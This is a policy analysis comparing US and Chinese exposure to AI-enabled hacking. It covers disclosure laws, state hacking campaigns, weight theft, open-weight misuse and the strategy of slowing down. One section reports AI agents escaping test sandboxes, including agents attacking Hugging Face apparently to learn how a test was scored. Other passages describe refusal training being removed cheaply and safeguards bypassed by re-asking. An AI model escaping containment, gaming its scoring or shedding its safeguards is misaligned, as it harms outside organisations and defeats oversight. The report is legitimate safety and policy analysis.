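Some of the repairs are to an organisation's internal systems, so they protect that organisation and its customers but not a Chinese competitor with systems of its own. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026), for example, describes using Mythos Preview on more than fifty of the internet company's own code repositories. Most new partners since June provide critical infrastructure. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says they come from more than 15 countries and include power, water and health organisations. It does not list the countries, but no Chinese organisation is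 publicly known to be among the partners.

Few publicly disclosed vulnerabilities are in Chinese-made software. The Chinese security company QiAnXin, in its *2025年中网络安全漏洞威胁态势研究报告* (2025), counted 23,351 vulnerabilities disclosed in the first half of 2025, of which 218 were in Chinese products, and described the Chinese number as rising. A share below 1 per cent doesn't show that Chinese software is safe, because fewer foreign researchers examine it and Chinese law restricts what researchers in China may publish.

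However, much of this software isn't wholly Chinese. Kylin, an operating system common in Chinese government offices, is built on Linux, so its developers can adopt fixes that Glasswing partners make to Linux. They still have to notice each fix and add it to their own version, which can fail to happen. In the FreeBSD case, a fix from 2007 was still missing from one copy of the code in 2026.

Fixes to shared software protect only the people who install them. BSA, a trade body for software companies, estimated that 66 per cent of software installed on Chinese computers in 2017 was unlicensed, compared with 15 per cent in the United States. People with unlicensed copies often avoid updates or can't get them. The estimate is old and comes from an industry that wants people to buy licences. Chinese offices have also bought a lot of newer domestic software since then, so the gap may be smaller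 now.

The United States has a similar problem with industrial equipment. *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure against Evolving Cyber Threats*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that many utilities run systems that their makers no longer support with updates. Operators once kept such machines off the internet, but many have since connected them so staff can manage them remotely. Chinese factories and utilities surely have old machines too, but good public figures on them are scarce.

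### Who can order repairs

Beijing has more power than Washington to make organisations fix their systems. Network operators in China must verify and repair the vulnerabilities they discover. They must also report any large security incident within four hours, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025). The limit is one hour if the incident is "particularly serious", according to Cybersecurity Help's *China mandates one-hour reporting for major cybersecurity incidents* (2025). A 2022 US law gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report an incident.

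The bigger difference is in what operators must do before an attack. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can order civilian federal agencies to repair a flaw by a deadline, but it can't order a private water company to do so. Depending on the sector, private owners hold between half and 85 per cent of American critical infrastructure. CSIS points out that federal security standards for electricity cover the main grid but leave out local distribution. Water systems serving more than 3,300 people must assess their risks every five years, but they don't have to send anyone the assessment.

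China's networks still have many vulnerabilities despite the state's legal powers. The China National Vulnerability Database received reports of 6,039 vulnerabilities at Party and government bodies, businesses and other institutions in the week of 6–12 January 2025, and 22,622 the week before. China's reporting system may catch more than others do, so these numbers don't prove that Chinese networks are less secure, but they do show that local offices have a lot to repair. An operator of critical infrastructure that refuses to make repairs faces a fine of at most 1 million yuan (roughly $140,000), which is small for a power company, though officials in Beijing have other ways to press a state-owned firm.

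### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

American officials use the name Volt Typhoon for a group of Chinese state hackers who break into infrastructure and stay there. In one case they spent nearly a year in the network of a small public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, without causing a blackout. CSIS says they were collecting information on how the utility ran its equipment and how the grid was laid out, which would help in planning a later attack.

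Salt Typhoon is mainly an espionage operation. Its hackers got into American telephone companies and looked for specific people's data, including Donald Trump's and JD Vance's when they were candidates in 2024. Two years later, the United States still couldn't say with confidence that the hackers were gone, according to CSIS's *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States*. Beijing denies responsibility for both groups.

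US intelligence agencies think that China could use such access in a war. *Taking a Bigger Byte* (Lin 2026), testimony to a congressional commission, quotes the agencies' 2026 assessment that if the US intervened in a conflict over Taiwan, Chinese cyberattacks would probably cause "significant but recoverable disruptions" to American transport. Such disruptions would be serious, but far less severe than the collapse some commentators describe.

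Neither campaign needed anything like Mythos. Lin stresses that the hackers mostly exploited known vulnerabilities and used the legitimate tools they found inside each network. Installing an update also doesn't keep out an intruder who already has a working password, so AI-assisted repairs would make new break-ins harder without ending existing ones. AI could help China's hackers mainly by letting them study many more small utilities at once. The FBI's director said in 2024 that these hackers already outnumbered his cyber staff by at least fifty to one.

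American defences have meanwhile weakened. *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China's Threat* reports cuts to CISA's budget and staff and to similar offices across the government. Ferren, who wrote it, also helped write the Biden administration's cyber strategy and is not a neutral judge of the Trump administration's. But the CSIS commentary also says the cuts have crippled the main US cyber agencies.

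### What China accuses the United States of

The Chinese government makes similar accusations against the US government. In 2022 a Chinese government virus-response centre and the security company 360 accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of hacking Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does military research. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security alleged that the NSA had broken into the National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's standard time. The ministry said an attack on the centre could have disrupted communications, finance and electricity. The NSA has not confirmed either allegation.

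An older case is better documented. In 2014 the *New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* reported, from documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had entered servers at Huawei's headquarters. The United States can therefore get into well-defended Chinese companies. It is not publicly known whether it also has access to Chinese power stations like the access Volt Typhoon had in Massachusetts, and a successful operation would stay secret.

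Ferren gives reasons to think that the United States would have more trouble breaking into Chinese networks than China has breaking into American ones. The Great Firewall filters traffic crossing China's border, Chinese law requires network operators to have security controls, and foreign attackers know fewer ways into China's homegrown technology. China still isn't impenetrable. One paper on US Cyber Command's reading list *China's Critical Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that Chinese military networks suffer from incompatible hardware and software. The list consists of papers by US officers, mostly student work, so it is weak evidence. Incompatibility makes systems harder to repair, but it also makes them harder to attack all at once.

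### China's 48-hour rule

Since September 2021 China has required companies to report vulnerabilities to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, still lists the rule as in force. Early accounts such as Paganini (2021), in *Chinese government issues new vulnerability disclosure regulations*, described it as an order to independent hackers. The actual duty is narrower. Duan and Xie (2021), in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, set out who must do what:

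| Who learns of the flaw | What the rule says |
|---|---|
| The maker of the product | Must report it to the ministry within two days, repair it promptly and tell affected customers |
| An organisation that runs a network | Must verify and repair flaws in its own systems |
| An independent researcher | May report it to the state, and may not normally publish it before the maker has dealt with it |

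Researchers are also forbidden to give an undisclosed flaw to anyone abroad except the product's maker. A Chinese researcher who finds a flaw in Windows can therefore tell Microsoft. But because Microsoft sells Windows in China, it may then have to report the flaw to the ministry within two days. The state can learn of the flaw this way even if the researcher tells only Microsoft.

The duty to report may be broader in practice. In *Sleight of hand*, a study for the Atlantic Council, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) think that companies must also report flaws in products they use. They note that regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business in 2021 after it failed to report a flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source library that it did not make. The text supports the law firm's narrower reading, but companies that remember Alibaba's case will probably report more than it requires.

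The rule should help defenders, because the ministry gets early warning and makers have to fix their products. It also helps the state's hackers. Cary and Del Rosso traced how reports pass from the ministry to China's national cyber-response centre, whose partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main foreign intelligence agency. An intelligence officer could therefore see a flaw while every user is still exposed to it. The public may get less warning than before. The response centre published fewer vulnerabilities in its database after the rule took effect, and in 2022 it almost stopped publishing those in industrial equipment.

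Microsoft said in 2022 that the rule had likely contributed to an increase in Chinese hackers' use of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. Cary and Del Rosso caution that this claim rested on less than a year of data. American agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own use, but no US law requires every software maker to report flaws to the government first.

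The same study describes a separate Ministry of State Security database that collected at least 1,955 vulnerabilities a year from 151 companies with a total of at least 1,190 researchers, or fewer than two per researcher. If Chinese models begin finding flaws at a rate similar to the one Anthropic reports for Mythos, the ministry will have far more vulnerabilities to choose from.

The rule could give Beijing some of Glasswing's results. Apple, Microsoft and Cisco are founding partners of Glasswing and sell products in China. If Mythos finds a flaw in one of those products, the company may have to tell the Chinese ministry before a fix exists. It is unclear how far this duty applies to flaws discovered at an American headquarters, and the companies have not said publicly whether they report them.

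### 360's tools and "one-way transparency"

The best-known Chinese response to Mythos is Tulongfeng, a flaw-finding tool. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360, presented it in June with Yitianzhen, which automates defence. Zhou warned of "one-way transparency", in which American organisations could use Mythos to search Chinese systems for flaws while China had nothing comparable.

Zhou is right about the unequal access. In April, the US government was arranging for federal agencies to use a version of Mythos, according to Insurance Journal (2026). If an intelligence agency has Mythos and a copy of a Chinese program, it can search the program for vulnerabilities with a better tool than the Chinese maker has. No public evidence shows that any agency has done this, but at least one has very likely considered it.

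"Transparency" is still too strong a word, and Zhou was promoting products that sell better when customers are worried. Knowing about a flaw in a program doesn't reveal who uses it or let an attacker reach the machines it runs on, and Ferren's point about scarce access applies here too. Chinese companies can also use their own models to search Windows and Linux for flaws.

The quality of those products is hard to judge. No independent tester has examined Tulongfeng, and 360 says the Chinese authorities have confirmed only about 3 per cent of the 3,432 vulnerabilities it claims the tool has found. 360 has not said how many the authorities checked, so the rest are not necessarily false.

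Earlier, in April, 360 said that its AI system had helped find nearly 1,000 vulnerabilities, more than 50 of them serious. One was a flaw in Windows, but Microsoft credits its discovery to researchers from Taiwan and South Korea, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm's AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos*. Eugenio Benincasa, who studies Chinese hacking at ETH Zurich, examined 360's claim closely. He thought that the system was significant but more like Google's Big Sleep, which speeds up particular stages of the work, than like Mythos. The article does not include his assessment of the June figures.

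The CSIS commentary mentions suggestions that China may have built its own version of Mythos several years ago. That claim is very hard to reconcile with Zhou's admission in June that Chinese models were still behind, or with the independent tests of those models. A secret military system could exist, but nobody has produced evidence of one.

Benincasa expects the reporting law to matter more than the quality of the tool. Even a mediocre system is useful to the state if its findings reach an intelligence agency before the public. This also makes Tulongfeng's value for defense ambiguous, because a flaw that 360 finds in Windows endangers Chinese users as well as American ones until Microsoft fixes it.

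### Is it like nuclear deterrence?

Zhou compares Mythos to a nuclear weapon. He argues that nuclear powers have avoided nuclear war because each could retaliate, so China needs an equivalent capability to deter the United States. *Mutually assured disruption* (Shen, 2026) quotes his call for a "reciprocal strategic deterrence capability".

The comparison with nuclear weapons works badly for individual vulnerabilities. A country can show that it has a nuclear missile and still have the missile afterwards. If China described a flaw to prove that it could break into a particular American system, the Americans would fix the flaw and China could no longer use it. This can also happen by accident, when a researcher who knows nothing of China's plan finds the same flaw and it is fixed.

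A rough formula shows what AI does to such an arsenal:

usable flaws held = flaws found per year × average years before someone repairs them

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 zero-day vulnerabilities in 2017 and estimated that they lasted 6.9 years on average. At that rate, an agency that finds 50 a year would hold about 350. If defenders using AI cut the average life to one year, the agency would hold only 50, and would have to find 350 a year to hold 350 again. Better models also help the agency find vulnerabilities, so the ability to keep finding them becomes more valuable than any collection of them.

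That ability is the best support for Zhou's analogy. It remains after any one flaw is fixed, and an opponent who knows about it has reason to be cautious. Existing access to a network can deter in the same way. Volt Typhoon's access may make an American president think harder about intervening over Taiwan, and discovering that access doesn't remove it from every utility.

Deterrence also requires attackers to believe that a particular act will bring a particular punishment, and hackers mostly don't believe this. China and the United States spy on each other constantly without treating it as war, and it can take months to establish who broke into a network. Ferren notes that Washington tried to set limits on the theft of trade secrets in 2015 and, more recently, on preparing attacks against civilian infrastructure, and that both attempts failed. A Chinese equivalent of Mythos would probably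 not stop American espionage, since American hacking skill has not stopped Chinese espionage.

Fear of retaliation might discourage a large attack on power or transport, because the victim would be more likely to identify the attacker and respond, perhaps by means other than a cyberattack. Each side also has reason for caution because an attack on software that both countries use can spread to the attacker's own country.

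Zhou's better argument for a Chinese Mythos is that China needs one to search its own software for flaws. He says China can't wait for its models to catch up before it starts looking. This argument has little to do with deterrence, because a country that repairs its systems becomes safer whether or not its rival fears retaliation.

### Which country is more exposed

China and the United States are about equally exposed through software they both use. Americans learn of some flaws first, but patches are public, and some advance reports may reach Beijing through China's 48-hour reporting rule. In both countries, organisations that update slowly are most at risk, including from criminals using open-weight models. China may have more offices that update slowly if unlicensed software is still common there.

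China is more exposed through software used only in China, because American agencies may have a better AI model for examining that software than its developers do. The danger is greatest for widely used government and industrial products that few outsiders have tested. It should shrink as Chinese models improve, though Anthropic's best model will improve as well.

It is harder to judge which country is more exposed to espionage. The publicly known breaches are much worse for the United States, where Salt Typhoon got into the telephone networks. But the Snowden documents are more than a decade old, and what American agencies have done in China since then is mostly unknown.

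The United States is probably more exposed than China to sabotage of essential services in a crisis. The long list of known Chinese intrusions makes this look more certain than it is, because American hackers may have similar access in China that nobody has disclosed. Giving more utilities access to Mythos would help only those with the staff to act on what it finds. For a town utility like Littleton's, replacing old equipment and checking for intruders would probably help more than finding more flaws, but that work takes money and staff, and CISA now has less of both to offer.

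## What does each country risk from its own models?

Hackers can harm a town utility whether or not its country makes AI. A country that develops advanced models also faces the risk that spies will steal them, criminals will misuse them, or the models will do things their developers never asked for.

The United States has more to lose from theft, since its best models are secret and ahead of everyone else's. It also has more known cases of AI agents breaking out of tests, though Chinese companies probably disclose fewer of theirs. Misuse of Chinese open-weight models threatens both countries. The victims identified so far are outside China, but anyone who wants to attack a Chinese company can download the same weights.

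### What a thief would gain

A competitor that distils Claude gets an imperfect imitation, and Anthropic can interrupt the copying. If the competitor stole Claude's weights instead, it would have the model itself. It could remove the safeguards and, with full access to the model, use Claude as an ideal teacher for its own next model.

The weights of even a very large model fit on a portable drive. If a model has 2 trillion parameters and each takes up one byte, the file is 2 terabytes. A connection that carries a billion bits a second could copy it in

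2 × 10^12 × 8 ÷ 10^9 = 16,000 seconds

or about four and a half hours. Developers can limit how fast data may leave the servers that hold the weights. At a hundredth of that speed the copy would take more than 18 days, which gives security staff much longer to notice.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND study by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, lists 38 ways to steal weights, including bribery and tampering with hardware. It also defines five levels of security. The highest is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states, and the researchers thought developers would need years of work and government help to reach it. Anthropic introduced stricter protections in May 2025, including limits on outgoing data. Under its policy at the time, these were meant to stop criminals and corporate spies, but Anthropic did not promise they would stop a government that singled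 the company out.

Chinese hackers do try to break into American technology companies. CrowdStrike (2026) attributes more than 58 per cent of state-sponsored targeted intrusions in the technology industry between April 2025 and March 2026 to groups linked to China. The headline of its announcement is about China stealing AI capabilities that it can't build, but the text mentions no stolen model weights. The figure covers technology companies of every kind, and CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks.

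There is no public evidence that anyone has stolen the weights of a leading closed model in either country. That is only mildly reassuring, because a successful thief would have every reason to keep quiet. The best-documented thefts involved other secrets. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and data centres for China's benefit. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had read OpenAI's internal discussions in 2023 but had not reached the systems where the company builds its models.

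### Less to steal in China, for now

Moonshot publishes Kimi K3's weights, so a spy would gain nothing by stealing them. A spy could still steal Moonshot's secrets, such as its training code and unreleased models, but the company has less to lose because it releases models openly.

DeepSeek's experience in January 2025 shows the difference. It blamed "large-scale malicious attacks" for outages at its chatbot, although one security expert suspected it might simply have had too many users, according to InformationWeek's *China’s DeepSeek Suspects Cyberattack as Chatbot Prompts Security Concerns*. Chinese state television blamed American hackers, but the Chinese research group XLab had traced the traffic to several countries, including China. XLab thought the attackers wanted DeepSeek's model, according to Novyny.LIVE's *China accuses US hackers of cyberattacks on DeepSeek*, but DeepSeek had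 already published R1's weights by the time the attacks peaked.

DeepSeek was not well prepared to guard anything more valuable. That same week, researchers at the security company Wiz found one of its databases open to the internet, with users' chats and secret keys among more than a million log entries. DeepSeek closed it quickly, and its security may have improved since. Much less is publicly known about security at Chinese developers than at American ones, so it is hard to say which country's companies would better resist a determined spy.

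Chinese developers have more to protect as they keep more of their models private. Alibaba now withholds the weights of Qwen4-Max, which makes them worth stealing. If Moonshot trains its unreleased models on rented servers abroad, they are also at risk because another company controls the building and the machines.

A thief would gain less from the best Chinese model than from the best American one. A Chinese developer with Anthropic's weights could skip several months of catching up, whereas an American developer with Alibaba's might learn some useful techniques but would probably still have a better model of its own. Smaller Chinese competitors would gain the most from stealing Alibaba's weights, as would an intelligence agency looking for weaknesses in a model that Chinese companies and officials use.

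### Misuse after the download

A developer that runs its model as a service can watch for people using it in attacks and close their accounts. In September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code against about 30 organisations around the world, and concluded that the Chinese state was behind the group. Over ten days Anthropic investigated, banned accounts and warned victims, but the hackers had already broken into a few of the targets.

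AISI points out that nobody can do this with downloaded weights. The effects of refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, remain in the weights but are often easy to undo. *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) largely removed them from one of Meta's models with further training that cost less than $200.

Safeguards barely affected AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro. V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

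The Taiwanese research company TeamT5 says that Chinese state-affiliated hacking groups more than doubled their attacks after they began handing routine work to AI, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. TeamT5 couldn't always identify the model, but found that the hackers favoured DeepSeek's models because they are cheap, fairly capable and have weak safeguards. It had seen no attacks that used the stronger Kimi K3, which it thought was too expensive for hackers to run.

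The attackers also use American models. One group used Claude Code to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company's network, and a Chinese seller of hacking software consulted ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank. TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, said Western models are highly sought after but take much more effort to misuse.

### The attacks in 14 countries

On 29 October CrowdStrike reported that a China-linked group it calls Vapor Panda had attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days. The group used ARTEX, a program that lets a language model carry out the steps of a break-in, and ran it mostly on a DeepSeek model. A person still chose the targets and gave instructions at decision points, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026).

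The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike told the news site CyberScoop the hackers had compromised about 140 organisations. That number includes intrusions in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence, and it confirmed what the hackers did inside only nine organisations. The speed of the operation is easier to establish, because CrowdStrike recovered records of the agents at work. One of its executives said a person hacking by hand enters up to 40 commands an hour, while this operation could exceed 1,500.

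It was also cheap. In one intrusion the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, 14 times as many as AISI allowed for an attempt at its simulated network. At the rates AISI calculated, they would cost roughly $17 with V4 Pro and $1,200 with Opus 4.5. CrowdStrike hasn't identified the exact DeepSeek model, so the true cost could be quite different, but even $1,200 would be small for an intelligence agency. A low price matters more to criminals, and to groups that want to attack hundreds of targets at once.

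It isn't publicly clear whether Vapor Panda downloaded DeepSeek's weights or paid for DeepSeek's own service. If it used the service, DeepSeek could have seen the requests and cut the group off, so the attacks would point to poor monitoring by DeepSeek rather than a problem with open weights. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that the group also used a second commercial model, which CrowdStrike could not identify.

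The public accounts name no Chinese victim. The targets included foreign ministries on several continents, 19 American organisations in fields such as defence and semiconductors, and telephone companies in the United States, Belgium and the Philippines. One would expect a Chinese espionage group to choose foreign targets. CrowdStrike would also probably miss most attacks inside China, where it has few opportunities to investigate. Its findings therefore show that a Chinese model helped hackers attack other countries, but they provide little evidence of how often such models harm China.

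Chinese organisations have good reason to worry about other users. According to iTnews, Google's researchers have seen extortion gangs using ARTEX since late August. Its developer withdrew the original code in October because of the misuse, but copies still circulate. A gang in another country could use ARTEX and a Chinese model to attack a factory in Guangdong as easily as one in Ohio.

### When the model itself is the attacker

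Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet and other people's computers. Agents from several companies got out of their sandboxes in 2026.

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. It thought the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests that were set up wrongly, the earliest in April.

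A week later Frontier Security, an American research company, reported that Kimi K3 had left a test environment developed by Britain's AI Security Institute. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg that the model reached the internet but did not attack anyone's website. The researchers warned that other capable models could probably find the same way out, according to Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox*.

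Kimi K3 did much less damage than the American models. But as *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* (Moon, 2026) points out, the version that escaped was the one Moonshot had released to the public. The American incidents involved unreleased models or ones with lowered safeguards. Moonshot can fix its own service, but people who downloaded K3 will keep the version that escaped.

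China has had at least one other case. In October Tencent disclosed that agents it used to test other companies' models had browsed the web in ways it hadn't intended. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that, according to researchers, agents linked to Tencent's cloud business had sought information from Amap, Alibaba's mapping service. Tencent said its own Hunyuan models were not responsible and that it found no sign of deliberate targeting.

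### Fewer incidents or less disclosure?

The number of incidents that the public hears about depends on four things:

known incidents = risky runs × chance of escape × chance someone notices × chance someone discloses it

A short list of Chinese incidents is poor evidence that Chinese models are easier to control. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese developers carry out a quarter as many risky runs as American developers, notice half as large a share of the escapes, and disclose half as large a share of those they notice. The public would hear about one Chinese incident for every 16 American ones, even if the models were equally likely to escape.

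Chinese developers probably carry out fewer risky runs, because running large numbers of agents takes a lot of computing power and Chinese companies have less to spare. Their models have also been weaker at hacking, so some escape attempts may have failed.

There is also good reason to suspect that less comes to light in China. Hugging Face announced the July attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret. An escape that harms nobody outside the company is much easier to hide. An American company reported Kimi K3's escape, and it could test the model because Moonshot had made it public. Outsiders don't have access to Qwen4-Max's weights or Moonshot's unreleased models. Chinese companies must report serious security incidents to the authorities within hours, but the public may not hear about them.

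American companies may be hiding incidents too. The United States is still probably more exposed to loss of control at present, because its developers run stronger agents in larger numbers. Having less computing power limits China's exposure, but this advantage will shrink as its developers obtain more chips.

### Chinese developers trim their models

Several Chinese developers reduced their models' hacking ability this autumn. On 24 October Moonshot said it had removed cybersecurity material from the later stages of training Kimi K3.1 Pro while keeping general programming tasks. It explained it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

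Moonshot measured the effect of the removal by comparing the trimmed model with a version trained without it. On an internal test of building attacks from known flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the untrimmed version succeeded on 90.5 per cent of tasks and the trimmed one on 81.0 per cent. The removal doubled the failure rate, but the trimmed model still did better than the original Kimi K3, so open-weight models became better at building attacks even with the precaution.

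In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a blog post written with AI assistance, Maier (2026) welcomes the comparison as something developers rarely publish. Moonshot found that the model's hacking ability grew as it received more general training, although no one set out to teach it to hack. Such an ability is hard to remove because much of what a model needs to attack software is ordinary programming skill. Moonshot also says the model trails closed models that have been public for at least three months, but its test is private, so outsiders can't check the claim.

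Tencent took a similar approach with Hy4, released on 4 November, limiting the model's security training to finding and fixing flaws. The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* lists the excluded subjects, which include penetration testing, or breaking into a system with its owner's permission to see how secure it is. Defenders also use penetration testing, so a model that can't help with it is less useful to them. Tencent's own specialists found no sign that Hy4 posed a higher risk of helping people break into software. Tencent promised to publish the weights and a report on its safety tests in the days after the release.

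Z.ai took a different approach with GLM-5.3 in August. Ding and Anderson report that it reviewed the model's security and told organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before publishing the weights. This gave those organisations time to fix the vulnerabilities, but the model could still do harm, as its later attacks on Firefox in Epoch's tests showed.

Beijing has encouraged this caution. In early November the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers. An official said China wanted security measures built in during development. Ding and Anderson give no details of the standards, so it is too early to say whether they will require more than companies already do.

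Ding and Anderson also link the developers' restraint to Beijing's draft ban on exporting attack tools. The draft can't fully explain Moonshot's restraint with K3.1 Pro, since it appeared only eight days before the model, and Moonshot must have chosen the training data earlier. But officials had been consulting developers since the summer, so the companies may have known what was coming.

Charles Li of TeamT5 suggests a less reassuring motive: Beijing increasingly treats hacking ability as a strategic asset to keep at home. Limiting the public model's hacking ability would fit that aim. Moonshot trained a more dangerous version for its comparison, and if it still has those weights, they would be valuable to both Chinese intelligence and foreign spies.

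### How the safeguards compare

No independent test of the trimming in K3.1 Pro or Hy4 appears to be public. The older Chinese models did badly in outside tests. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to build attacks or break into a simulated network. They tested the American models with some of the safeguards used in their public versions switched off, to measure the models' full ability, so the results do not directly compare the two countries' safeguards.

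Those safeguards help but are far from perfect. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), AISI said it had found ways around the protections of every system it tested, though this was getting harder. Experts took about ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later.

Which safeguards a developer can use depends largely on whether it publishes the weights.

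| Safeguard | Examples | After someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Watching for misuse and banning accounts | Anthropic, OpenAI | Stops working |
| Passing risky requests to a weaker model | Anthropic's Fable 5 | The user can leave it out |
| Training the model to refuse | Most developers | Often easy to undo |
| Removing attack material from training | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Hy4 | May partly survive |
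| Warning software makers before release | GLM-5.3, Mythos Preview | The repairs remain, where people install them |

Removing dangerous material from the training data is the most promising way to make the weights themselves safer, and some evidence suggests the effect can last. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered material useful for biological weapons out of a small model's training data. Extensive attempts to retrain the model failed to give it that knowledge, though it could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

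Moonshot's version is probably weaker. The earlier researchers filtered the data from the start, whereas Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, which had already been pretrained. The new model may therefore retain anything K3 learned about hacking during pretraining. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing attack material balanced cost and effectiveness well but could not eliminate the risk.

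American safeguards are stronger overall because the companies keep control of their models. But an attacker who can't get past them can use a Chinese open-weight model instead, if it is good enough for the job. AISI sees the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. Once an open-weight model catches up, Anthropic's refusal to help an attacker does little to protect hospitals in either the United States or China.

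## Would Beijing exploit American restraint or match it?

Hospitals in both countries would have more time to repair their systems if American and Chinese developers held back together. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for American companies to slow down and for an eventual arrangement with China in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026). Within two days, President Trump described such efforts as part of a conspiracy, and a Chinese state newspaper called the essay a plan to contain China.

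Chinese developers would probably keep working through an American slowdown. They have too few chips and rely too heavily on American models to gain much from a brief one, but a slowdown of a year or more would be a real opportunity. So far Beijing has agreed to exchange warnings about AI incidents and to keep humans involved in military decisions, but not to slow its developers.

### Withholding a model is different from slowing down

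When the United States withholds a model from foreigners, as it did in June, it keeps its lead, because the developer still has the model and can use it to build the next one. Beijing can exploit the restriction by letting Chinese companies sell to the customers who lost access. It can also match the restriction by withholding China's best models, which the October draft would give it the power to do.

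If American developers slow down, their lead can shrink. China could exploit that restraint by carrying on and catching up, or match it by slowing down too. The June order is therefore poor evidence of how China would react to a slowdown. Z.ai's advertising that month showed only that Chinese companies like winning customers, which was already clear.

### When does slowing down pay?

A simple rule is that a country gains by slowing down if

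H > q × C

where H is the harm it avoids, q is the chance that its rival does not reciprocate, and C is the cost of falling behind. Suppose, purely for illustration, that H is 2 and C is 5. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the rival carries on, the expected cost is 1.5 and slowing down pays. At 50 per cent the expected cost is 2.5 and it doesn't. The break-even point is 2 ÷ 5, or 40 per cent.

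C matters as much as q, although people who disagree about slowing down often focus on q. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI doesn't give the winner a "decisive strategic advantage" (enough power to dominate everyone else), the loser can catch up later, so losing is much less frightening. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of what people can.) If C were 3 instead of 5, the United States could accept even a 60 per cent chance that China carried on.

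The two countries would put different numbers into the rule:

| | For the United States | For China |
|---|---|---|
| A lag of several months | A short slowdown leaves it ahead, so C is small. C grows with every month. | It is already behind, so slowing down alone would make the lag longer. |
| China's shortage of chips | Chinese developers can do less with the opening, which lowers C. | Lost time is harder to make up later, which raises C. |
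| Unequal exposure | It runs more of the strongest agents, so it has more harm to avoid by slowing them. | Much of the harm it fears would come from American models, so H is small if it slows down alone. |

Once the United States has visibly slowed down, Beijing no longer has to guess whether it will, and can compare the harm it would avoid by slowing down too with what it would gain by carrying on. Suppose that catching up is worth 3 to Beijing and that matching American restraint would avoid a harm of 1. If Beijing were sure of catching up, it would carry on. If the shortage of chips reduced its chance to one in four, the expected gain would be only 0.75, which is less than the harm avoided, so matching would be better.

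But the harm China avoids by matching American restraint may also be small. If the most dangerous models are American, an American slowdown removes most of the danger by itself, and Beijing benefits without giving anything up.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) sets out a fuller version of this choice, in which each country can race or pause. The result depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of the technology, and how uncertain it is that the technology will work. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, which applies the model to Amodei's essay, uses the name "Subversion" for the case that is dangerous for the United States, in which the leader pauses and the laggard sprints. In the model, that case ends when the laggard fears a catastrophe more, not when its chip supply is cut. Sharing evidence of accidents with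 Beijing might therefore do more good than another chip rule, although a chip rule could still limit how far the laggard gets.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a more pessimistic answer. In its model, both countries may race even though both expect to end up worse off. If winning the race is worth −1, because of the risk of disaster, and coming second is worth −3, each prefers to win. A voluntary pause doesn't change these payoffs, so according to the paper it would probably not last. That conclusion depends on how bad coming second is assumed to be, which is the same disagreement about C in another form.

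### How much of its lead would the United States lose?

The most careful attempt at an answer is ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, which estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American progress. It calls this learning "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding behind one another. Drafting includes distillation, but also using published research, stealing secrets, and buying training materials that become cheaper a few months after American developers first pay for them.

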